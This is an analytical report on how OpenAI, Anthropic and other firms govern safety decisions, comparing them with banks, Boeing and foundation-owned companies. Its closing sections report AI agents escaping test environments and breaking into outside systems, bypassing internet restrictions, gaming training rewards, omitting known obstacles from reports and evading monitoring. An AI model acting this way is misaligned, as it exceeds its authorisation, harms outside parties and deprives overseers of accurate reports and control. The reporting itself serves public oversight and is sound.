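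Suppose the imaginary company's model, which sometimes helps users break into networks, belonged to OpenAI. Internal advisers would assess it and recommend whether to release it, and Altman or someone he designated would decide. If the decision was to launch on Monday, the committee could order a halt, even if the model met every threshold in the company's safety framework. The committee could not treat the $2 billion as a reason against the delay. If the company ignored the order, the Foundation could enforce its contract with the company or replace the directors, and California could go to court in San Francisco.

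The committee has more formal power over a release than Anthropic's trustees, who would have to win a board vote that depends on a director the founders can block. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could intervene if the committee's members allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Nobody outside Anthropic and its stockholders appears able to intervene in a similar way against its trustees.

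The committee's effective power is harder to judge. OpenAI hasn't published the September 2024 document that sets out its detailed powers. The committee's members work part-time and oversee a company with thousands of employees, so Not For Private Gain calls for the Foundation to give them full-time staff and expert consultants. The members also depend on the company for information. If Murati's testimony is accurate, she was given false information about whether a model needed a safety review while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and a committee of outsiders would be easier to mislead.

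If the committee ordered a short halt, staff would probably accept it, for the reasons given earlier. A long halt that put the value of their shares at risk might lead them to threaten to quit again, as they did in 2023, and Microsoft is no longer the only company that would hire them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. He asked for $150 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the restructuring. OpenAI replied that he had wanted a for-profit company too, provided he controlled it, and was now trying to harm a competitor.

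The trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, produced most of the testimony about 2023 but no ruling on OpenAI's mission. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. For the first claim to be on time, the jury would have had to find that the harm came after August 2021, but OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

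Musk said he would appeal the verdict to the Ninth Circuit. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported his promise but did not confirm that he had appealed. It explained that the appeal his company xAI filed in the same court over the summer was in a separate case about trade secrets.

Musk lost because he sued too late, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its obligations as a charity. The case also shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce a nonprofit's mission. Musk lost even though he was a founder, had given $38 million, and could afford any lawyer. The two attorneys general are the only outsiders who have changed OpenAI's structure.

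### Raising money with the Foundation in control

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The company lost $39 billion in 2025. One analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) said OpenAI "doesn’t have a lot of other places to look" for the money it needs.

The filing is confidential, so the terms OpenAI would offer public investors aren't known. Under the present charter, the Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors after a listing, and it would have to approve any new stock that carried a vote on directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could even sell all its ordinary shares and keep control through Class N. They belong to a coalition of more than 50 groups that has asked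 the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose such risks before it lists. They also reported that California was still investigating the company.

Bracy and Aguilar presented this as a danger to investors. It might improve safety, because a Foundation that had sold its shares would have no financial stake in the next release. It would then be more like Anthropic's trust, but with more control over the board.

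In late September Altman postponed the IPO until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reported him saying that public investors might press the company to put their expectations above safety. But OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, enough to cover about nine months of losses at the 2025 rate. Private investors can also make demands, and SoftBank's terms in 2025 put more direct pressure on OpenAI's structure than most public shareholders could.

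The record so far suggests that the need for capital weakens some mission protections more than others. OpenAI gave up the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, both of which could have cost investors enormous sums if the company succeeded. It kept the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the committee's power to halt a release, which cost investors nothing until someone uses them. Even these survived only because two state attorneys general insisted, and both are elected officials whose successors may care less.

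The Foundation's directors can also give up Class N, since the California memorandum leaves that decision to them. They have little reason to while money is easy to raise. But if OpenAI ran short of cash and a rescuer asked for control, they would face much the same choice as the directors of MPower, the student lender, who handed their company to its creditors.

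## What other industries show about boards and safety

OpenAI's and Anthropic's current governance structures are too new to have much of a record, but older industries have long ones. Large banks entered the 2007–2008 financial crisis with very different boards and risk controls, which let researchers compare how they fared. Charitable foundations have controlled some Danish companies for generations.

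### Banks with powerful risk officers

A bank can take a risk that earns a little money nearly every day and loses a huge amount once a decade. Traders collect bonuses in the good years, so someone else needs the power to stop them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether American banks that gave someone this power did better in the 2008 financial crisis.

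Their sample was 72 listed banking groups, which held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about a bank into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that officer was an executive of the group;
- whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives;
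- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's.

The study's main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average bank and one stronger than five-sixths of the sample, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found a similar pattern from 1995 to 2010, even when they compared each bank with itself in other years.

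This is the best evidence for conventional governance with strong controls, because the banks were ordinary listed companies. It also suggests that the risk officer's standing matters more than the title. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, yet some did far worse than others. Even in 2009, fewer than half had their chief risk officer among their five best-paid executives.

A cautious bank might both hire a strong risk officer and take fewer risks, without the first causing the second. Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker controls over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that changing attitudes to risk couldn't explain the whole result, but they admitted that the two explanations are very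 hard to separate. The same difficulty affects any comparison of AI companies with and without a trust.

Banks that scored higher on the index of risk controls had better share returns during the crisis, but the index wasn't associated with returns in other years. A chief executive who weakened the risk officer in a calm year therefore probably wouldn't have seen the share price fall. The same may be true of an AI company that weakens its safety controls when it has never had a serious accident.

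### Boards that served their shareholders

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards generally had worse share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They scored boards on features such as independence, transparency and committee make-up, which most people would have called good governance.

Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* covers 164 banks in 32 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets. The average bank lost shareholders 52% of their money. The worst-performing quarter lost 85% and the best-performing quarter lost 15%. Investors had earlier rewarded the risks that turned out worst. In 2006, the banks that later did worst returned 39%, compared with 26% for those that later did best.

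In an earlier draft, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, Beltratti and Stulz (2009) studied a smaller sample of 98 banks and found that each extra point on the board index was associated with a return about 5 percentage points lower. The worst-performing quarter of banks scored about 3 points higher than the best-performing quarter, which would account for roughly 15 of the 71 percentage points between their returns. Banks with more capital also did better, much as an AI company with two years of cash can more easily afford a delay.

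The likely explanation is that these boards did their job by encouraging managers to pursue the profits shareholders wanted from mortgage securities and similar businesses. Slides from a talk, Stulz (2012), *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, add that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were already closer to default in 2006, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

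Stulz also described his research with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, which found that American banks whose chief executives owned more stock did worse in the crisis. James Cayne had about $1.1 billion in Bear Stearns shares and Richard Fuld had more than $900 million in Lehman Brothers shares, and both banks collapsed. Their stakes gave them a strong reason to avoid ruin, but they apparently thought the risks were good for shareholders and for themselves. The Anthropic founders' much larger stakes therefore don't guarantee that they will be cautious.

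The two bank studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured whether anyone inside the bank could restrain the people taking risks, while Beltratti and Stulz measured how well the board served investors. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more independent directors tended to have stronger risk controls, so independence probably isn't harmful in itself. But an independent director's role may still be to make sure shareholders get the risks they want.

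Both studies are about losses to shareholders, which aren't the same as harm to the public. A bank that takes too much risk usually hurts its own investors first, but an AI company could do harm mainly to outsiders, which a study of share prices would miss. The banks also had decades of daily share prices, published accounts and a crisis that hit all of them at once. There are only a few leading AI companies, and no comparable crisis has hit them.

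### Risk committees that the law requires

After the crisis, Congress tried to spread good risk management by law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer.

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen, compared banks that had to adopt risk committees or risk officers with other banks, including some of similar size just below the thresholds. It found no evidence that either control changed how much risk a bank took. The result is less certain for risk officers because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold for one of the tests, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues noted in a 2023 summary. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found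 that risk did fall after the law passed, but not because of the committees or officers.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that banks forced to set up a committee became no safer. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law did show lower risk, especially if the committee's members knew a lot about risk. The researchers interviewed people who chair these committees and concluded that they really do challenge managers, though tasks required by regulators take up much of their time. (Few chairs would describe their own committee as a rubber stamp, of course.)

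Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when its London office lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. One loss at one very large bank doesn't prove much, but it fits the other results.

This is a reason to expect less from the board committees promised in the White House Accord, since some of the companies may be setting one up mainly because the government asked. If AI companies resemble banks, such a committee will do little unless its members know enough to question the testers, and unless the directors want to hear the answers.

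### What Boeing's board didn't monitor

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) describes a company with many of the controls that defenders of conventional governance recommend, none of which covered whether its aircraft were safe. Boeing's audit committee was responsible for risk, its chief compliance officer reported to that committee, and internal auditors worked from a yearly review of the company's main risks. Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, took these facts from a complaint by Boeing shareholders and the documents attached to it, and they were never tested at trial.

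In 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing could either design a new aircraft, which might take ten years, or put larger engines on its existing 737, which would take about six. The board approved the second option, the 737 MAX, in August 2011. Three people at the meeting said that no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The directors asked about the schedule, the choice of engine and the penalties in customers' contracts. They then let the chief executive settle the final specifications without returning to the board.

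The new engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up in flight. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor detected too steep an angle. The software relied on a single sensor of a type known to fail. In 2013 engineers proposed a way to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Boeing also told regulators too little about the software and didn't explain it in the pilot manuals.

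The warnings inside Boeing never reached its directors. Staff could report safety concerns to a review board of middle managers, but that body had no link to the company's board. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the factory wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. When he said the military had shut down operations over less serious problems, his superior replied that "the military isn't a profit making organization".

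On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon estimated that without a software fix the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two or three years. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the crash a week after it happened. His half-page message called the fleet safe and didn't mention MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crash. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS, he told directors that this was "categorically false". The aircraft kept flying until a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

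The directors in this account never set up a way to hear about the danger, so they didn't weigh it and decide to accept it. That supports the conventional view that better information would prevent many bad decisions. But outside directors who had spent years discussing production rates could have asked about safety at any meeting, and apparently seldom did. A trust or a foundation might have chosen directors who were more interested in safety.

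### The ruling, the settlement and what came after

Zurn ruled on 7 September 2021 that the shareholders could sue the directors for failing in their duty to monitor critical risks. She accepted two grounds for the suit, which the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) summarises as the directors having no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignoring red flags between the first and second crashes. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a complaint about Muilenburg's retirement pay.

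Boeing's directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing and the Ongoing Evolution of Director Responsibilities* (2021). The shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, so the money went to Boeing. The directors' insurers paid it. The crashes had cost Boeing $22.5 billion by 2020, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, and the settlement was about 1% of that. The case gave directors at other companies a good reason to discuss safety at board meetings, but Boeing's own directors lost little money.

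The board had already set up a safety committee in 2019, removed Muilenburg as chair that October and replaced him as chief executive soon afterwards. His successor, David Calhoun, had been a director since 2009 and was on the board when it approved the 737 MAX. The settlement required an ombudsman for staff concerns and an additional director with aviation safety experience.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Boeing's board had set up its safety committee more than four years earlier. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but it hadn't fixed the quality problems at the factory. The FAA responded to the blowout by limiting how many 737s Boeing could build each month.

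Parts of this story could easily happen at an AI company. A rival announces a better product, the board approves a fast response, and management decides the details without consulting the board again. An AI company's board could also have an excellent risk committee that spends its time on chip supplies and cloud contracts rather than safety.

Aviation has safeguards that AI mostly lacks. Boeing needed the FAA's approval before airlines could fly the 737 MAX, even if it obtained that approval partly by leaving things out. After the crashes, investigators recovered the flight recorders and identified the cause fairly quickly, whereas an AI company might never learn that its model had helped someone plan an attack. Boeing also took six years to develop the plane, which gave its directors dozens of meetings to raise questions. An AI company's directors may have one meeting between the first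 worrying test result and the planned release.

### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has the longest experience with something like OpenAI's structure, the industrial foundation. This is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business. It has no owners and must follow the charter its founder wrote. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still controls Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares but about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

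In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer than others, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and had much more stable ownership. So a nonprofit can control a commercial company for a very long time without ruining it.

Selection could explain some of this. A founder is more likely to give a foundation a profitable company with a secure market than a struggling one. Breweries and insulin makers also tend to generate steady cash, while the leading AI companies need to raise enormous sums. When Carlsberg wanted money for a large acquisition in 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation changed its charter to let it own as little as a quarter of the company's shares, provided it kept a majority of the votes. OpenAI's nonprofit made much the same trade in 2025.

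Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that foundation-owned companies tended to perform better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's. They suggested that separation helps a foundation judge managers objectively. This counts against the heavy overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

None of this research measures safety. A company can survive for a century and treat its employees well while still harming other people. Individual cases don't settle the matter either. In 2017 Novo Nordisk paid about $58 million to settle American claims that its sales staff had played down a cancer warning on Victoza, a diabetes drug. Other drug companies have paid far more over similar claims, but nobody seems to have compared the rates. Citing Danish foundations as evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit will make it safer assumes that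 patient owners run safer companies. That may be true, since a patient owner can wait three months for a safety test, but the owner must also think the test is worth the delay.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 that a controlling foundation can win a dispute with a company's board. Novo Nordisk was losing American sales to its rival Eli Lilly, and the Foundation wanted larger changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the Foundation's own chair took over that November. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, Novo Nordisk's staff didn't revolt. But the Foundation's charter includes supporting the company's commercial success, and the Foundation used its votes to make the company compete harder.

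### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a test of a weaker arrangement, in which a commercial group owns the company and a separate board looks after its mission. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. The merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the social mission and protecting the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and could choose the chief executive after consulting the board. The independent directors generally chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

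The arrangement lasted about twenty years without an open conflict. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory because doing so was inconsistent with its values. Unilever faced boycotts, and several American states sold their investments in the company. In June 2022, Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to the local licensee, who could then keep selling the ice cream in the occupied territory under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

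The independent board sued, arguing that the sale broke the merger agreement. In August, a federal judge refused to block the sale because the board hadn't shown that it would cause irreparable harm, and the two sides settled in December.

The board and Unilever were back in court in November 2024, when the board accused Unilever of stopping Ben & Jerry's from publicly supporting Palestinian refugees and of threatening to dismantle the board. The board later added that Unilever had decided to remove the chief executive, David Stever, because of the brand's activism, and had done so without the consultation their agreement required. Unilever rejected the claims. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the independence he had negotiated was gone.

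Unilever separated its ice cream business that December into a new listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over Ben & Jerry's. Magnum soon imposed a nine-year limit on service on Ben & Jerry's independent board and described the change as better governance. Term limits often do improve governance, but this one also removed three directors, including Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the board and had led its fight with Unilever.

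The dispute is over politics, not safety, and people who dislike the board's opinions may think Unilever was right. Still, it shows how an owner can weaken a board. The agreement gave the board authority over the mission, but the owner could sell part of the business, choose the chief executive and eventually change who qualified to be a director. An AI company's parent could use similar methods against an internal safety board, for example by transferring a model to another subsidiary and releasing it from there.

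Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation are in a stronger position than the board at Ben & Jerry's, because they elect or appoint directors of the company itself. DeepMind is a closer match, since its founders sought independence from Google until 2021. If Google had agreed to a mission board but kept control of the budget and the computers, that board might have faced the same problems as Ben & Jerry's board.

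It would also have had much less time. The judge took about seven weeks to rule on the sale of the Israeli business, which is quick for a court but too slow to stop a model release.

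## Which safety decisions of 2026 cost something, and what produced them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each slowed down or held something back in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. They made these decisions within days or weeks, without waiting for a court or a regulator. It helps to compare the decisions by what the company gave up, who decided, which governance body is on record as acting, what prompted the decision, and what else could explain it.

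### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its own research systems, and it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Almost any company would have done that much, since leaving the service running would have risked more break-ins and lawsuits.

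OpenAI had more choice about its next decisions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. It had also expanded its monitoring of models at work, and this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But work on customer products continued, so the company mostly lost research time rather than immediate sales.

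OpenAI had another reason to slow down after tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

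By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating but decided that its safeguards were strong enough to release Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. The company had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It released Astra within days of the announcement, but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

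About four weeks passed between the public warning and the release. OpenAI had never announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time it would have spent on ordinary preparation.

### A second pause, for six days

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and on 25 September it announced that it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It said it would never resume training the model involved, so it lost whatever it had already spent on it.

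Condon (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause that Friday, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI attributes the pause to the chatbot incident, and the technical details support that account. Still, a company facing bad headlines would also have been glad to announce something decisive.

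Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how long its training pause would last. The article quoted Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, who asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the hole and resume training as soon as possible.

OpenAI's training pause lasted six days. The company resumed training on 1 October but didn't say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had cut off internet access, used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this as "building an offline world" for its models. These changes are more than a patch, although six days is a short time to investigate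 a root cause.

Outsiders couldn't fully confirm that OpenAI's systems were safer. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the evaluators said they hadn't verified the fixes.

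### GPT-6.1 Astra and what replaced it

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1, an improved Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company's milder verdict that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

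OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in place of GPT-6.1, which it had planned for October. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned October date. In the meantime, OpenAI could still sell the original GPT-6 Astra, and it had added two other GPT-6 models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. So it gave up an announcement at its own conference and a few weeks of the extra revenue a better version would have brought in.

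OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 fits the definition of a costly safety choice, but the cost was modest and the motive partly commercial. OpenAI said the model hadn't been good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts would object to both faults, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if it cared only about keeping customers.

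The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, wasn't clearly more honest than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's account of OpenAI's safety report, says the two did about equally well in most of the company's alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently about the unreported obstacles. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse on these points, but OpenAI still released a model with a known weakness in honest reporting less than two months after withholding one partly for that reason, and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

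### What Anthropic withheld and halted

Anthropic announced in early April that it wouldn't release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's skill in cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. This is probably the clearest costly safety decision of the year, because Anthropic withheld a working product without a break-in forcing it to.

Other motives could have contributed. A company short of chips gives up less by limiting sales of a large model, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its abilities. Anthropic also gave up less through the restriction as time went on. By August it was selling Claude Fable 5 generally, with safeguards that block prohibited cyber activity, and providing Mythos 5 without those safeguards to partners.

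Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes several less visible decisions from the first half of the year:

- In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards.
- In April, it froze all changes to the tasks it used in reinforcement learning for about a month, and found problems with more than 10% of them.
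- From early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

Anthropic would have wanted some of this work anyway. It admitted that messy code had built up in its training systems, and the theft of Mythos would have hurt its business as well as the public. But the work did take engineers away from product development. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considered slow for the company. He attributed this mainly to models that compared poorly with rivals', not to the redirection of engineers. Customers might still have noticed in the summer that the company had built fewer features in the spring.

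Anthropic's summer pauses, like OpenAI's, followed security incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Days later the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August the tests and most of the paused training had resumed, with new monitoring.

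Anthropic could perhaps have kept the July incidents quiet. It said the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. But it began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and by then journalists and officials were likely to ask every AI company whether it had found something similar.

### Meta's Muse model

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse AI model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He had a reason to emphasise the delay, because he was suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and the delay implied that a company could look after safety by itself. It isn't clear how long the delay lasted or whether Meta had a finished model to sell.

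If Zuckerberg's account is right, a founder whom nobody can remove also held back a product.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic gave up its most demanding safety promise seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of its board. According to Axios, it had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. An earlier version of the policy included an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

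Semafor reported that, under the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and regular Risk Reports about its models.

Suppose Anthropic were training a model that its safeguards couldn't control, and a rival was four weeks behind. The old terms would have required Anthropic to stop, unless the rival's own conduct triggered the exception. Under the new terms, it could continue training if it decided that a four-week lead was too small.

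Anthropic's reasoning was much like the earlier example of companies A and B. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it wouldn't really help anyone for Anthropic to stop training.

Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change showed safety methods weren't keeping up with AI capabilities. He also worried that without fixed triggers, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

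The critics are right that a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, and the new terms removed the promise in just those cases. A company with a comfortable lead can pause at little risk even if it never promised to. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. To its credit, the company openly admitted that it wouldn't stop alone, which is more useful to governments and rivals than a promise it would have broken.

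The board almost certainly took part. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust, which had no veto. No trustee or director is publicly known to have objected, and the trust's appointees are not known to have tried to restore the pledge in April and May, when they held a majority. They may have found the company's argument convincing, as many careful people do.

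Anthropic paused some of its training that same summer, though it no longer had to. The pause lasted only weeks and covered only the riskier training, and OpenAI was holding back its largest run for much of that time, so neither company lost much ground to the other. The February policy would matter more if safety required a six-month pause while OpenAI kept training.

### The decisions compared

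The table leaves out OpenAI's emergency shutdown in July and the three days of training that Anthropic discarded. "None known" means there is no record that a board, committee or trust made the decision.

| Decision | What the company gave up | Who spoke for it | Governance body on record | What set it off | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | Two weeks on models for release, longer on its largest run | The company | None known | The Hugging Face break-in | Fear of lawsuits, damage to its own systems |
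| OpenAI delays Astra and restricts its cyber abilities, August | Up to four weeks, and some cybersecurity customers | The company | None known | Test results | Fear of blame for attacks by users |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Six days and one unfinished model | The company | None known | An agent reached the internet | Bad press about government websites |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | 17 to 47 days of sales of an upgrade | The head of safety systems | None known | Failed tests | Customers' dislike of unreliable agents |
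| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April | Sales to most customers | The company | None known | The model's skill in cybersecurity | Shortage of chips, publicity |
| Anthropic freezes training tasks and moves engineers, April | About a month of changes to those tasks, and most new product features | The company, which credited its security team with leading the security work | None known | Faulty training tasks, fear of attackers | Commercial need to protect its models |
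| Anthropic pauses tests and riskier training, summer | Several weeks of some training | The company | None known | Break-ins at three organisations | Fear of lawsuits, OpenAI's example |
| Meta delays Muse | Unclear | Mark Zuckerberg | None known | Safety and security concerns | An unfinished product |

### Nobody has said who decided

OpenAI's August announcement of its first pause lists its author as "OpenAI". It gives dates, the length of the pause and the cost of monitoring, but doesn't name anyone who ordered the pause or could have refused. Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, publicly defended the decision on GPT-6.1, but that doesn't establish that she made it.

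Rosenbacke and colleagues propose four things that a company should be able to produce when it claims someone can say no: an identifiable person who owns the decision, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI and Anthropic can produce the last three for their summer pauses, but neither has published who owned the decision. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a worried director insisted on a pause or the chief executive chose it for publicity.

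OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the final say on releasing Astra, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), so it presumably at least allowed the September launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, hadn't commented publicly on the summer's incidents by early September, and OpenAI didn't answer questions about his position. Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, saying that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 nineteen days later. His arrival may have made a difference, but the model had failed its tests and OpenAI might have shelved it without him.

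A committee can also influence a company without giving an order. If managers expected Kolter and Christiano to reject GPT-6.1, they had a reason to withdraw it first. This is the best argument that OpenAI's structure contributed to the decision. To test it, outsiders would need to know whether managers consulted the committee and what its members said.

The committee's power over releases is less relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says that a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible, so a committee could have reviewed every product launch that year without discussing that model.

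The timing of Anthropic's decisions doesn't match the trust's formal power. The trust's appointees held a majority on the board for 38 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge and announced the limits on Mythos Preview before that period, and it paused its riskier training afterward. Some of the security work took place during those 38 days, but Anthropic credited its security team with leading that work. The trustees may have given private advice throughout.

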